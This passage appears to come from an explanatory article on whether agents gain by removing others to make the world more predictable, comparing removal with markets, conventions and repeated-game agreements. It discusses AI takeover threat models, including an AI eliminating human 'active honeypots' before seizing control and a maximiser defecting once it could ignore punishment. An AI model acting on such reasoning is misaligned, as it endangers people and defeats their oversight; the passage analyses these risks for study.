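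Gallow's agents compare plans without effort, so his model leaves out another possible reason to remove people. If ten other agents each have three possible moves, an agent must consider 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 combinations of moves, and removing one of the ten cuts that number to a third. An agent with limited time to think might therefore gain by removing others, even if its goals gave it no bias towards acts that leave less to chance.

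As with the carpenter sorting her screws, making others more predictable is worthwhile only if the planning it saves outweighs the effort and the loss of whatever they would have done for the agent. The attempt would also turn possible partners into rivals with reason to make their behaviour more random and complicated, so the agent would have more to work out when it had least time. Sotala suggests that people could prepare "active honeypots", defences that make the human response much harder to model. An AI system might have to eliminate these before it could take over, which would warn people of its plans.

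### Agreement, rules and trade

Agents can also make one another more predictable without removing anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each firm in a perfectly competitive market can treat the others as passive features of its environment. A baker can use the price of bread and the cost of flour to decide how many loaves to make, without knowing what any other baker wants. Real markets are rarely so simple, but even an ordinary price can greatly reduce how much a buyer needs to find out about the seller.

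Hobbes's solution was a government that punishes people who break promises. If the punishment is worse than the gain from breaking a promise, people can rely on each other without examining each other's motives. Shared conventions can provide some of the same assurance. Chiva Gil and colleagues propose that makers of self-driving cars develop a common prediction model as an industry standard. They cite a concern that, without a common driving convention, companies might compete by making cars that exploit other cars.

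To compare these options with removal, suppose a farmer who cares only about her income shares a river with neighbours who take water at unpredictable times. Trading with them earns her 30 a year, and planning around them costs her 20 a year, or only 5 if they all agree on a rota. She could also pay 100 once to drive them away, which would end both the trade and the need to plan. She would then gain nothing from them each year, compared with 25 under the rota and 10 if she did nothing. But if the trade earned her only 3 a year, she would lose 2 a year even with the rota, and would do better to drive them away if she expected to farm there for more than 50 years. Her incentive to remove her neighbours depends mostly on how much they offer her and how long she would otherwise have to plan around them.

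The rota also has to last. Suppose keeping to an agreement is worth 3 a year to each of two parties. A party that breaks it gets 5 that year while the other gets nothing, and both get 1 a year from then on, because the injured party never cooperates again. If the chance that they deal with each other again after any given year is δ, keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is worth more if δ is more than one half.

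This reasoning fails if both parties know when they will deal with each other for the last time. Neither can punish the other after that, so both break the agreement in the last year. They then have nothing to lose by breaking it the year before, and so on back to the start. If a maximiser expected that by a known date it would be strong enough to ignore any punishment, it would be in much the same position, and others who knew the date would have little reason to trust the maximiser even now.
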